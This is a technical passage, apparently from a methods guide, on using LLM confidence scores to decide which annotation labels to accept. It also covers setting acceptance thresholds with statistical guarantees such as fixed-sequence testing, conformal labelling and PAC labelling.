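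Written reasoning can also make a label's probability misleading. Once a model has written "the sister's statement confirms treatment, so the answer is", the next token is almost certain to be "Yes", even if the earlier steps were doubtful. The probability then measures whether the label follows from the reasoning. A project that wants the model to reason first will probably need a different score. In question-answering experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the models reasoned first, average log-probability was a weak guide to which answers to withhold. Of the answers selected using this score, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% for a method based on repeated sampling.

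Some teams can't get the probabilities because their model provider doesn't return them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among these services. Teams that run open-weight models on their own machines, as the suicide researchers did for privacy, can get the probabilities.

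### Stated confidence

Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 works with any model, and the score is easy to explain to a caseworker. Cook and Song got a better ranking when the model gave its label first and its confidence second. Asking about one label at a time also helps. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had models choose disaster-related tweets for a person to check. Scoring each tweet separately was more reliable than showing a model the whole list and asking for its least certain labels, which sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets.

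The main practical weakness is that models give very few distinct confidence scores. On a set of film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Any threshold must accept or decline all reviews with the same score. Declining 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold declined 39.7% for 98.7%. A project that needed 98% would have to send another 16% of the reviews to experts because the first threshold fell 0.1 percentage points short.

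If token probabilities are available, they can smooth the scores. The program takes the probability of each possible digit instead of only the digit the model wrote:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95" after giving the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and is certain of the 5. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a score of 87 + 5 = 92. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct scores from eight to several hundred, and the model then had to decline only 28.1% of reviews to reach 98% accuracy. The average AUROC over four datasets hardly changed (0.670 against 0.661), so the benefit was mostly finer control over coverage.

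Published comparisons can also make coarse scores look better than they are. When a score has only a few values, a plot of accuracy against the share of declined files has only a few real points, which many researchers join with straight lines. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system declines everything, so the last line passes through points that no real threshold produces. When Merdjanovska and colleagues recomputed the area under the curve with steps instead of lines, repeated sampling fell from first to last among five methods.

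Newer models state their confidence more accurately on average, but the improvement is uneven. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models released in 2025, and 0.48 for other chat models. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. By the usual formula, a constant answer of 50% would score 0.25.

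The task seems to matter as much as the model. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models whether bibliographic references were genuine, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) includes a test on logic problems. The two tests differ in more than subject, but the gap between them is large:

| Model | Task | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Checking references | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic, before solving | 0.341 |
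| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic, after solving | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checking references | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic, before solving | 0.483 |

Sonnet's confidence scores on the logic problems were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after it had worked through the problems, with AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. A long chain of reasoning can apparently make a model more confident in a wrong answer. A team whose model reasons about each file could ask for its confidence both before and after the reasoning, and check which score better separates errors from correct labels.

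A model's average calibration error can also differ from its error at the top of the confidence scale, where a system accepts labels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same overall calibration error, 0.12. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12, so only GPT-5.2's top-level answers would have been safe to accept without review. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average near 98, but got about 82% right. With a threshold of 90, a system would have declined almost nothing and accepted most of the errors. In the same test, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and somewhat overconfident when it was buried.

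Training can improve stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applied calibration training to a model that had often been confidently wrong, and afterward most of its errors came with low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning cannot reward lower confidence scores if the model starts out always giving nearly the same high one. Teaching the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

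### Repeated sampling and agreement between models

Repeated sampling needs only the labels themselves. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, asked each question five times with some randomness, took the majority answer, and measured how scattered the answers were by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the samples that gave answer $a$. For a yes/no variable, five samples allow only three results: unanimous ($H = 0$), four to one (0.50) and three to two (0.67). The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o made so few errors on the 130 prompts that its interval ran from 0.51 to 0.77. Semantic entropy, a better-known variant, first groups answers that mean the same thing. With fixed labels there is nothing to group, so a project can skip that step.

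Sampling gave the weakest confidence score in Cook and Song's comparison, but a version of it did very well for Zhang and colleagues. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. If a model has not learned who wrote a song, it can give a different name each time it is asked. But a model that misreads a codebook rule can only choose "Yes" or "No", and it will usually repeat its choice, as Llama-3-70B almost always did on the suicide variables. For variables like those, unanimous samples are very weak evidence that the label is correct, and each extra sample requires another call.

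Different models are less likely to share a misreading. Farr and colleagues had three models label political stance, ideology and the framing of news about gun violence. They added up the confidence gaps of all the models that chose the same label, so a label scored highly when several models chose it with high confidence. This combined score averaged 66.8 on their scale, compared with 64.2 for a single model's gap, 57.9 for raw probability and about 55 for stated confidence. In one test, the least confident fifth of the labels contained about half the errors.

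The combined score was best in six of nine tests, but it dropped to 54.3, close to random order, on one of the ideology tests. Models trained on similar text can misapply a category in the same way, and their agreement then raises confidence in the wrong label. The three models also varied widely in quality, and all are now old.

### Self-verification

Another approach is to show the model its own label and ask whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the next token is "True", relative to "False". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

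| Model and test | Length-adjusted probability | Self-verification | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

The figures in the table are AUROCs. The first column uses an answer's log-probability divided by its length, and the last uses the total log-probability. On the science questions, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate with self-verification, 33% with total probability, and under 1% with the length-adjusted score. Unlike self-verification, total probability needs no second call. On TruthfulQA, total probability was better than self-verification for Qwen-7B, and TinyLlama's self-verification gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

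Phalod suggests, but does not prove, that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning more easily than a false belief. If so, the method should catch the error when a model overlooks the sister's remark about psychiatric treatment. It would do little when a model believes that an antidepressant in the toxicology report is enough for a "Yes", because the model will apply the same belief when it checks the label. Including the codebook rule in the checking prompt might help correct false beliefs like this one, though Phalod's experiments had no codebook.

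In some of these tests, self-verification also improved the ranking but made calibration worse. A team could still fit a threshold to the score, but would need to recalibrate it before using it in a cost formula.

### Probes on internal activations

While a model reads a file and writes a label, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the label is right. To train one, a team runs the model on files that experts have labelled, saves the activations, and marks each of the model's labels as right or wrong. Subramani and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of the answer and train a probe on one layer at a time. On multiple-choice questions, probes on the later layers worked best.

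They scored six models by how useful the confidence was for deciding when to trust an answer, averaged over different levels of risk, with 1 for a perfect score. The middle column shows what a simpler correction of the model's own probability achieved:

| Task | Raw probability | Recalibrated probability | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calling software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
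| Summarising papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement over the raw probability came from recalibration. Like the probe, recalibration needs labelled files, but it doesn't need access to activations. The probe added a good deal for software tools and almost nothing for summaries. A team should therefore recalibrate first and then check how much room for improvement remains.

Activations may hold information that token probabilities don't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. However, this result is about the confidence the model will state, not whether its answer is right.

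The team can use a probe only if it can read the model's internals, and it must train a new one whenever the model changes. A probe also learns the errors in its training labels. If abstractors often missed family crises, a probe trained on their labels will give low confidence scores when the model correctly finds a crisis that the abstractor overlooked. Labels that two experts agreed on are better for training, even if there are fewer of them.

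### Simulated annotators

For a low-agreement variable, the more useful quantity may be the chance that experts would agree with the label. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried to estimate this for models that judge which of two texts people prefer. Their method puts a few examples labelled by one annotator into the prompt, reads the model's label probabilities, repeats this with examples from other annotators, and averages:

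$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

$E_j$ stands for the examples from annotator $j$. The researchers used five annotators with five examples each. If the five prompts give "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the label is "Yes" with a confidence of 0.68, the mean of the five.

They tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences:

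| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Same examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Examples with the majority's labels | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Examples with each annotator's own labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Simulated annotators cut the calibration error by more than half, and examples with random labels cut it by nearly half. Most of the gain must therefore come from varying the prompt and averaging the results, and only a small part from imitating particular people. So a project with one label per file can get most of the benefit without knowing who labelled what, but the score is weak evidence about how any particular expert would read a file.

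The score picked out contested items to some extent. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements for each item in another set of chatbot conversations. People mostly agreed even on the items that the system declined, where an average of 81.5% chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on the items that it judged. The declined items did not differ noticeably in length or in how many words the two texts shared, so the system was not simply declining items based on these surface features.

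These results are from 2024, and the weaker models of that time gained the most. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the calibration error on AlpacaEval fell from 0.293 to 0.058. A current model may be better calibrated to begin with and gain less. In a system that passed doubtful items from cheaper models to more expensive ones, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% at the same target for human agreement, and more than quadrupled the cost.

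### Prompting or training a model to abstain

If a team skips the score and tells the model to answer "uncertain" when in doubt, coverage depends on how the instruction is worded. Kim and colleagues had four models check 150 references under four versions of their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on between 2.0% and 8.7% of the references, depending on the version, and GPT-5.1 on between 0% and 19.3%.

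The wording also changed the other answers. With instructions that encouraged uncertainty, Sonnet wrongly flagged 1.5% of the genuine references it ruled on, down from 12.1% with the standard prompt, but it also caught only 66.7% of the fabricated ones, down from 90.9%. The extra "uncertain" answers were too few to explain that drop, so the model must have started calling some fabricated references genuine. A threshold outside the model avoids this side effect because it affects only which labels are accepted.

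Training a model to abstain is a more serious competitor. Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *SelectLLM*, build selective prediction into fine-tuning and report better abstention than standard methods on three question sets, one of them about medical concepts. To compare training with thresholds fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. They then split the risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

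$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net share of answered questions that training corrected, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. A threshold changes no answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero. In the ten-file example at 80% coverage, the model had mislabeled both declined files, so $G_{\text{dis}} = 1$ and the risk is 0.30/0.8 − 0.25 = 12.5%, as before.

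TruthRL, the trained system studied most closely, was rewarded with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6% without training, so TruthRL was no better than a good threshold at choosing what to decline. It still had a lower error rate because training had also improved its answers.

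That suggests training the model only for accuracy and using a threshold on its confidence score to decide which files it labels. With a probe as the score, this combination averaged an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, while TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. All three were small, and they were tested on answering factual questions from memory, not on applying a codebook to a document.

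The stronger argument for a threshold is that it gives control over coverage. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a higher reward did not always make it abstain more. If an agency loses two of its four reviewers, it can lower a threshold the same afternoon to send them fewer items. Accuracy training, however, sometimes made the model's token probabilities and self-checks less reliable guides to its errors, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe lost less reliability because the researchers refitted it after training. Any project that fine-tunes its model on codebook labels should test its confidence score again afterwards.

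### Testing scores on a single variable

The best score depends on the model, the prompt and the task, so a team has to compare a few candidates on its own files. Label probability and stated confidence are easy enough to collect for every variable, and a second model is worth adding where the budget covers its labels. Each score should rank the same set of labels, because a method that also changes the labels, as simulated annotators do, can otherwise score better just by being more accurate. The team should focus on selective risk near the coverage it expects to use, because AURC also averages over coverage levels the team will never choose.

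The number of errors in the sample limits how much such a test can show. With 300 files and 45 wrong labels, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. That is precise enough to distinguish label probability from a score with an AUROC near 0.57, but not to choose between scores at 0.75 and 0.72. With only ten errors, a team can learn very little about any score and may do better to label more files before choosing. If every candidate score stays close to 0.5 on a sample with plenty of errors, thresholds will not help with that variable. Either the model must then be accurate enough to label every file, or people must label them.

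## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Once a team has a score that ranks a variable's labels reasonably well, it has to choose the lowest score it will accept. Taking the score at face value often lets through more errors than the project allows, and so does picking the threshold that did best on a labelled sample.

### Why the obvious thresholds fail

Accepting every label with at least 90% confidence keeps errors within 10% only if the score is well calibrated at the top of its range. Jung and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4-turbo, which had to pick the summary that people preferred in each pair. Disagreement with people stayed within 10% in only 42.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On chatbot conversations, with an 85% cut-off and a 15% limit, the rule met the limit in 0.1% of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) followed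 the same protocol on four datasets, and on two of them the cut-off never met the target.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, applied a 90% cut-off to GPT-4o's stated confidence on three text-labelling tasks. The last column assumes that experts label the declined texts correctly, and the middle one follows from the other two:

| Task | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Completed-dataset error |
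|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 17.8% | 17% | 3.0% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 62.5% | 16% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 50.4% | 14% | 7.1% |

On every task, about one in six or seven accepted labels was wrong. Whether the finished dataset stayed within a 5% error limit depended mainly on how many texts cleared the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 95% cut the finished dataset's error to 1.1% or less, but the model then labelled only 2.7% of the misinformation texts.

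Choosing the threshold on labelled data does not by itself guarantee the target error rate. Jung and colleagues took 500 labelled records and picked the lowest threshold at which GPT-4-turbo's observed error was under 10%. This threshold accepted 57.7% of the summary pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

A small sample of accepted records can easily have a lower error rate than the true one. If the true error rate is 8%, a sample of 30 accepted labels has a 30% chance of containing at most one error, which is an observed rate of about 3% or less. Searching for a threshold makes this worse, because the search tries many thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that looks acceptable, which tends to be one where the sample happened to contain unusually few errors.

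### What a small sample can rule out

To get a guarantee, the team replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. It starts from a calibration set, which is a set of expert-labelled records drawn at random from the work to be done. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ of these records and $k$ of the accepted labels are wrong. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate $b$ that solves

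$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of being misled that the project will tolerate, so 90% confidence means $\delta = 0.1$. If the true error rate were above $b$, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 10% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the same bound in terms of the beta distribution. A spreadsheet can compute the bound as BETA.INV(0.9, k+1, n−k).

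With no errors, the equation shrinks to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For a limit of 5%, $0.95^{44}$ is just over 0.1 and $0.95^{45}$ is just under it, so the team needs 45 accepted records without an error. Each error it finds raises the number:

| Errors among accepted records | Accepted records needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |

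The observed error rate has to be well below the limit, and the margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With 500 accepted records, at most 18 may be wrong, or 3.6%. Stricter limits require many more records. Even with no errors, a 2% limit requires 114 accepted records and a 1% limit requires 230. Declined records don't count towards these figures, so if the threshold accepts 30% of files, getting 45 accepted records requires a calibration set of about 150.

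### Fixed-sequence testing

The bound holds for one threshold that the team chose in advance. If the team checks 50 thresholds, it has 50 chances to accept a bad one by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore test only a few thresholds and demand more evidence at each. Their algorithm sorts $m$ calibration records by confidence and runs a binary search of about $\log_2 m$ steps, dividing $\delta$ equally among them. With 500 records there are nine steps, each with $\delta = 0.011$, so meeting a 5% limit takes 88 accepted records without an error, instead of the 45 needed for a single threshold.

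They tested the algorithm on image classifiers, with far more calibration data than most annotation projects could collect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, about 5,000 calibration images were enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, at more than 78% coverage. On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the right category would be among the classifier's five best guesses for 98% of accepted images, at almost 60% coverage.

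Jung and colleagues avoid dividing $\delta$ by using fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trials:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, write down a list of thresholds from strict to lenient.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted records and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound with the full $\delta$.
3. If the bound is within the limit, move to the next threshold and repeat.
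4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

This procedure guarantees that selective risk is within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because of the stopping rule, it needs no correction for the number of thresholds. A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate is above the limit. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. Later thresholds add no further risk because the procedure reaches them only if that one passes.

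Suppose a team has 500 calibration files, a 5% limit and 90% confidence:

| Threshold | Files accepted | Errors | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 9 | 9 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 360 | 15 | 12 | Fail |

The team uses a threshold of 0.85, which accepts 60% of the files. If it had chosen the lowest threshold with an observed error under 5%, it would have used 0.80, where 4.2% of accepted labels were wrong.

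### Where the testing should start

If the team had started its list at 0.99, which accepts only 20 files, all labeled correctly, the upper bound would have been 10.9%. The procedure would have stopped there without approving any threshold, even though 0.85 would have passed. A threshold that accepts no files has an even higher bound, 100%.

This happened in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a study that tried to suppress false alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest threshold suppressed no alarms, so the first test had no evidence. An earlier version of the system, which used fixed-sequence testing, approved none of the 45 combinations of data split and error limit.

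The list should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough records to pass, and 45 is a bare minimum. If the true error rate at the starting threshold is 2%, the chance of passing a 5% limit is as follows:

| Records accepted at the start | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 40% |
| 105 | 2 | 65% |
| 200 | 5 | 79% |

The team can't choose the starting threshold by checking which ones pass on the calibration data. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) states that the order of testing has to be independent of that data. The team can instead choose the starting threshold using the confidence scores of files outside the calibration set. If 30% of those files score above 0.93, starting at 0.93 should accept about 150 of 500 calibration files.

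If the team doesn't know where on the list to start, *Learn then Test* (2021) allows several starting points, provided the team divides $\delta$ among them. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this version to language models that abstain, spacing the starting points evenly over the list. Two starts raise the minimum for a 5% limit from 45 clean records to 59, and four raise it to 72. These few extra records are worthwhile because additional starts reduce the risk of approving nothing.

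A good list of candidates doesn't make up for a small sample or a very strict limit. In the work on label-free checks, dividing $\delta$ among all candidates never led to an approval in 300 calibration draws, while the two best fixed orders succeeded 23 and 22 times. No order succeeded at a limit of 0.5%. Approval at that limit would take 460 accepted records even if none of them were wrong.

Fixed-sequence testing also works best when errors become steadily more common as the threshold falls. If some wrong labels get the highest scores, the procedure may stop early. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses a case where a model must pick the best of many candidates and this pattern does not hold. Its method first narrows the candidates to a shortlist that is very likely to contain the human choice, then selects one or abstains. A variable with dozens of codes,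 such as psychiatric diagnosis, might need a similar method.

### From cheap models to expensive ones

Jung and colleagues built fixed-sequence testing into a cascade, in which a cheap model labels what it can and passes the rest to a stronger one. Their cascade went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo and used simulated annotators to score confidence. They set the cheapest model's threshold on all the calibration records, then set the next model's threshold on the records the first model declined, and so on.

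Each model gets an equal share of $\delta$, which for three models is 3.3%. The chance that any of them exceeds the limit is then at most 10%. If every model stays within the limit, so does the cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs. For a 5% limit, each model needs at least 67 clean records instead of 45. The later models also have fewer records to work with, and those are the difficult ones that the earlier models did not label.

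On the summary pairs, the cascade met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of splits, close to the theoretical guarantee of 90%, with 55.7% coverage. GPT-4-turbo with the uncorrected threshold covered just two percentage points more and met the target about half as often. On the chatbot conversations, the cascade met the target in 91.0% of splits and had slightly higher coverage than GPT-4-turbo alone (63.2% against 60.9%), so the guarantee came with little loss of coverage in these tests.

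The method can also save money. Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the chatbot conversations. For a target of 80% agreement, a cascade ending in GPT-4 covered 77.6% of the items at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. A cascade of weaker models, without GPT-4, met the target in 90.8% of splits and covered 68.3% of items at 12.6% of the cost. These models are old and the prices have changed, but the method doesn't depend on either.

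An uncertain label may need more evidence rather than a stronger model. Badshah and colleagues had a model judge whether answers to factual questions were right. When its confidence was too low, it searched the web and tried again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3-14B reached a judgment on about 45% of the trivia questions without searching. An annotation project could do the same by having the model read the complete file whenever its confidence is too low after reading the summary.

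They chose the two thresholds by searching all pairs for the one with the most coverage, but the bound holds only for a pair fixed in advance. They therefore also report a stricter version that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 20 candidates for each threshold, there are 400 pairs, and a 5% limit would require 162 clean records. Testing the pairs in a fixed order would usually require fewer.

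### Conformal labelling

A project may be content to meet its limit on average. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, propose a method for this called conformal labelling. It compares each unlabelled file with the calibration records that the model got wrong:

1. Have experts label $n$ randomly drawn records, and set aside the $n_0$ records that the model mislabelled.
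2. For each of the $m$ unlabelled files, count how many of those errors had higher confidence than the file. Add 1 and divide by $n_0+1$. The result, called a p-value, is small when the model is more confident about the file than it was about nearly all its known mistakes.
3. Sort the files by p-value and find the last position $j$ at which

$$p_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha\, j\,(n+1)}{m\,(n_0+1)}$$

4. Accept the model's labels on all files up to that position.

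Here $\alpha$ is the error limit, and the p-value leaves out a random tie-break that the full method uses. The inequality can be read as an estimate of how many accepted labels are wrong. Suppose the model mislabelled 50 of 500 calibration records, and there are 10,000 files to label. The method estimates that the model will mislabel about 1,018 of them (10,000 × 51/501). At a threshold that accepts 6,000 files, 14 of the 50 calibration errors also pass, so the p-value at that threshold is at most 15/51, or 0.294. Multiplying 1,018 by 15/51 gives an estimate of about 299 wrong labels among the 6,000 accepted, which is just within a 5% limit.

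The threshold accepts 300 of the 500 calibration records, as 0.85 did in the earlier example. Conformal labelling allows up to 14 errors among those 300, while fixed-sequence testing allows only 9, which leaves a safety margin. Conformal labelling guarantees that the error rate among accepted labels is at most 5% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the rate in a single run can exceed 5%.

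Huang and colleagues measured how often that happens. They set a 10% limit for Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each calibration size:

| Calibration records | Runs above the 10% limit | Error rate that 90% of runs stayed under |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 45% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

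A larger calibration set makes a breach smaller but no less likely. With 1,000 records, a team can expect to land slightly above or below 10%.

In exchange, conformal labelling accepts more labels. On medical multiple-choice questions with a 10% error limit, Qwen3-32B labelled 38.3% of the questions under conformal labelling and 15.7% under Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which ran at 80% confidence. The average error rates were 9.9% and 4.6%, respectively. The gap in coverage was smaller for a more accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled 80.1% of the MMLU questions under conformal labelling and 73.1% under Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

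The number of errors in the calibration set matters more than its size, because the p-values depend on those errors. Huang and colleagues found that results varied a lot with 10 calibration errors and much less with 50. A model that is wrong on 10% of records would need a calibration set of about 500 records to produce 50 errors.

If the calibration sample contains no errors, there is nothing to compare the files' confidence scores with, so the inequality depends only on the sample size. At a 5% limit, 19 clean records are enough to accept every label. If the model's true error rate is 10%, a sample of 19 is clean about 14% of the time, and the whole dataset would then contain 10% errors. The guarantee holds on average because the method accepts far fewer labels in most other samples. A project that will label its files only once should still collect more records before relying on such a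 result.

### PAC labelling

PAC labelling limits completed-dataset error. The name stands for "probably approximately correct". Candès and colleagues describe it for a fixed collection of records:

1. Run the model on every record and rank the records by confidence.
2. Draw a random sample from the collection and have experts label it.
3. For each threshold, count the sampled records that the model would label and get wrong. Compute an upper bound on the share of such records in the whole collection.
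4. Lower the threshold for as long as the bound stays within the limit. Accept the model's labels above it and have experts label everything else.

If the experts make no mistakes, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This procedure doesn't require a correction for the number of thresholds or a carefully chosen starting point. Lowering the threshold never removes a wrong machine label from the dataset, so it never reduces the error. The procedure can safely start at a threshold that accepts nothing, because the error there is zero. Selective risk can fall as the threshold is lowered and is undefined when nothing is accepted, so fixed-sequence testing takes more care.

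With a sample of 500, a 5% limit and 90% confidence, up to 18 sampled records can be both accepted and wrong. Those 18 errors are 6% of the accepted labels if the threshold accepts 300 records, and 18% if it accepts 100. The limit therefore gives little protection to someone who acts on a single machine label.

Candès and colleagues tested it on the three text tasks with a 5% limit and 95% confidence:

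| Task | GPT-4o's error on all texts | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |

These savings are modest because GPT-4o's stated confidence did a poor job of separating right labels from wrong ones. An image classifier with a better confidence score saved 59.6% of the expert labels on ImageNet. The guarantee also slightly reduced the savings on political bias, where the simple 90% cut-off happened to meet the limit and saved 17.8%. But nobody could have known that the cut-off met the limit without the experts' labels.

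Correcting GPT-4o's confidence scores raised the saving on political bias slightly, from 13.7% to 16.7%. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the articles into five groups by the outlet's political leaning, then adjusted its confidence in each group to match its accuracy there.

### Routing between models

On political bias, PAC labelling saved 14% of expert labels with GPT-4o alone and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. With a router that chose between the two models for each article, it saved 42%.

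Candès and colleagues trained the router, a small model, on a set of fully labelled articles to reduce the number of labels that experts would have to supply after thresholding. They point out that sending each article to the model more likely to be right would fail, because a model that was always right but always reported low confidence would get every article, and all of them would then go to an expert. The router also learned a new confidence score to replace the models' own, so some of the gain may come from the better score and not from the choice of model.

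The router still more than doubled the savings from GPT-4o alone when the researchers also counted the price of the models' labels. Training the router requires labelled articles, which add to the cost, so the router is more attractive for 100,000 records than for 2,000.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for three sources of labels. A fast model labels the records with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The method chooses the cheapest pair of thresholds whose upper bound on total error is within a set limit. On 500 mathematics problems with a 5% limit, the combination saved 78.5% of the cost of expert labelling, while PAC labelling saved 70.9% with only the fast model and 67.2% with only the reasoning model. On general knowledge questions, the combination saved 49.4%, barely more than the 49.0%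 saved with only the fast model.

Jung and colleagues' cascade saved 43.4% on the same mathematics problems, but it had to meet a harder requirement, because its error limit applies only to accepted labels and the experts' correct labels don't count toward it. The savings also depend on an artificial price for expert labels. Zeng and colleagues set the price of one label equal to the cost of generating 32,768 tokens, which is far less than the cost of an hour of an abstractor's time. With a realistic price for experts, the cost of the models would hardly matter, and the best method would be the one that sends the fewest records to experts.

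An extra model can even increase the total cost. On the general knowledge questions, PAC labelling with the reasoning model and its stated confidence cost 6% more than having experts label everything. The method accepted so few of the model's labels that the project paid for the model's answers and still had to pay experts to label nearly every question.

### What the guarantees assume

All three procedures require the calibration records to be a random sample of the work. If the files are a fixed set, the team can easily draw the sample from it. PAC labelling requires nothing more, because the draw is its only source of randomness, but its guarantee covers only that set. The other two guarantees can extend to new files only if those files come from the same source in the same mix. Jung and colleagues calibrated on the output of some chatbots and tested on others, and still met the target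 in more than 90% of splits, but no theorem guarantees this when the data change.

The records also have to be independent. If a child-protection agency has several reports on each family, a model that mislabels one report may mislabel the others on the same family, so 90 reports on 45 families may provide little more evidence than one report on each. The simplest remedy is to sample one report per family.

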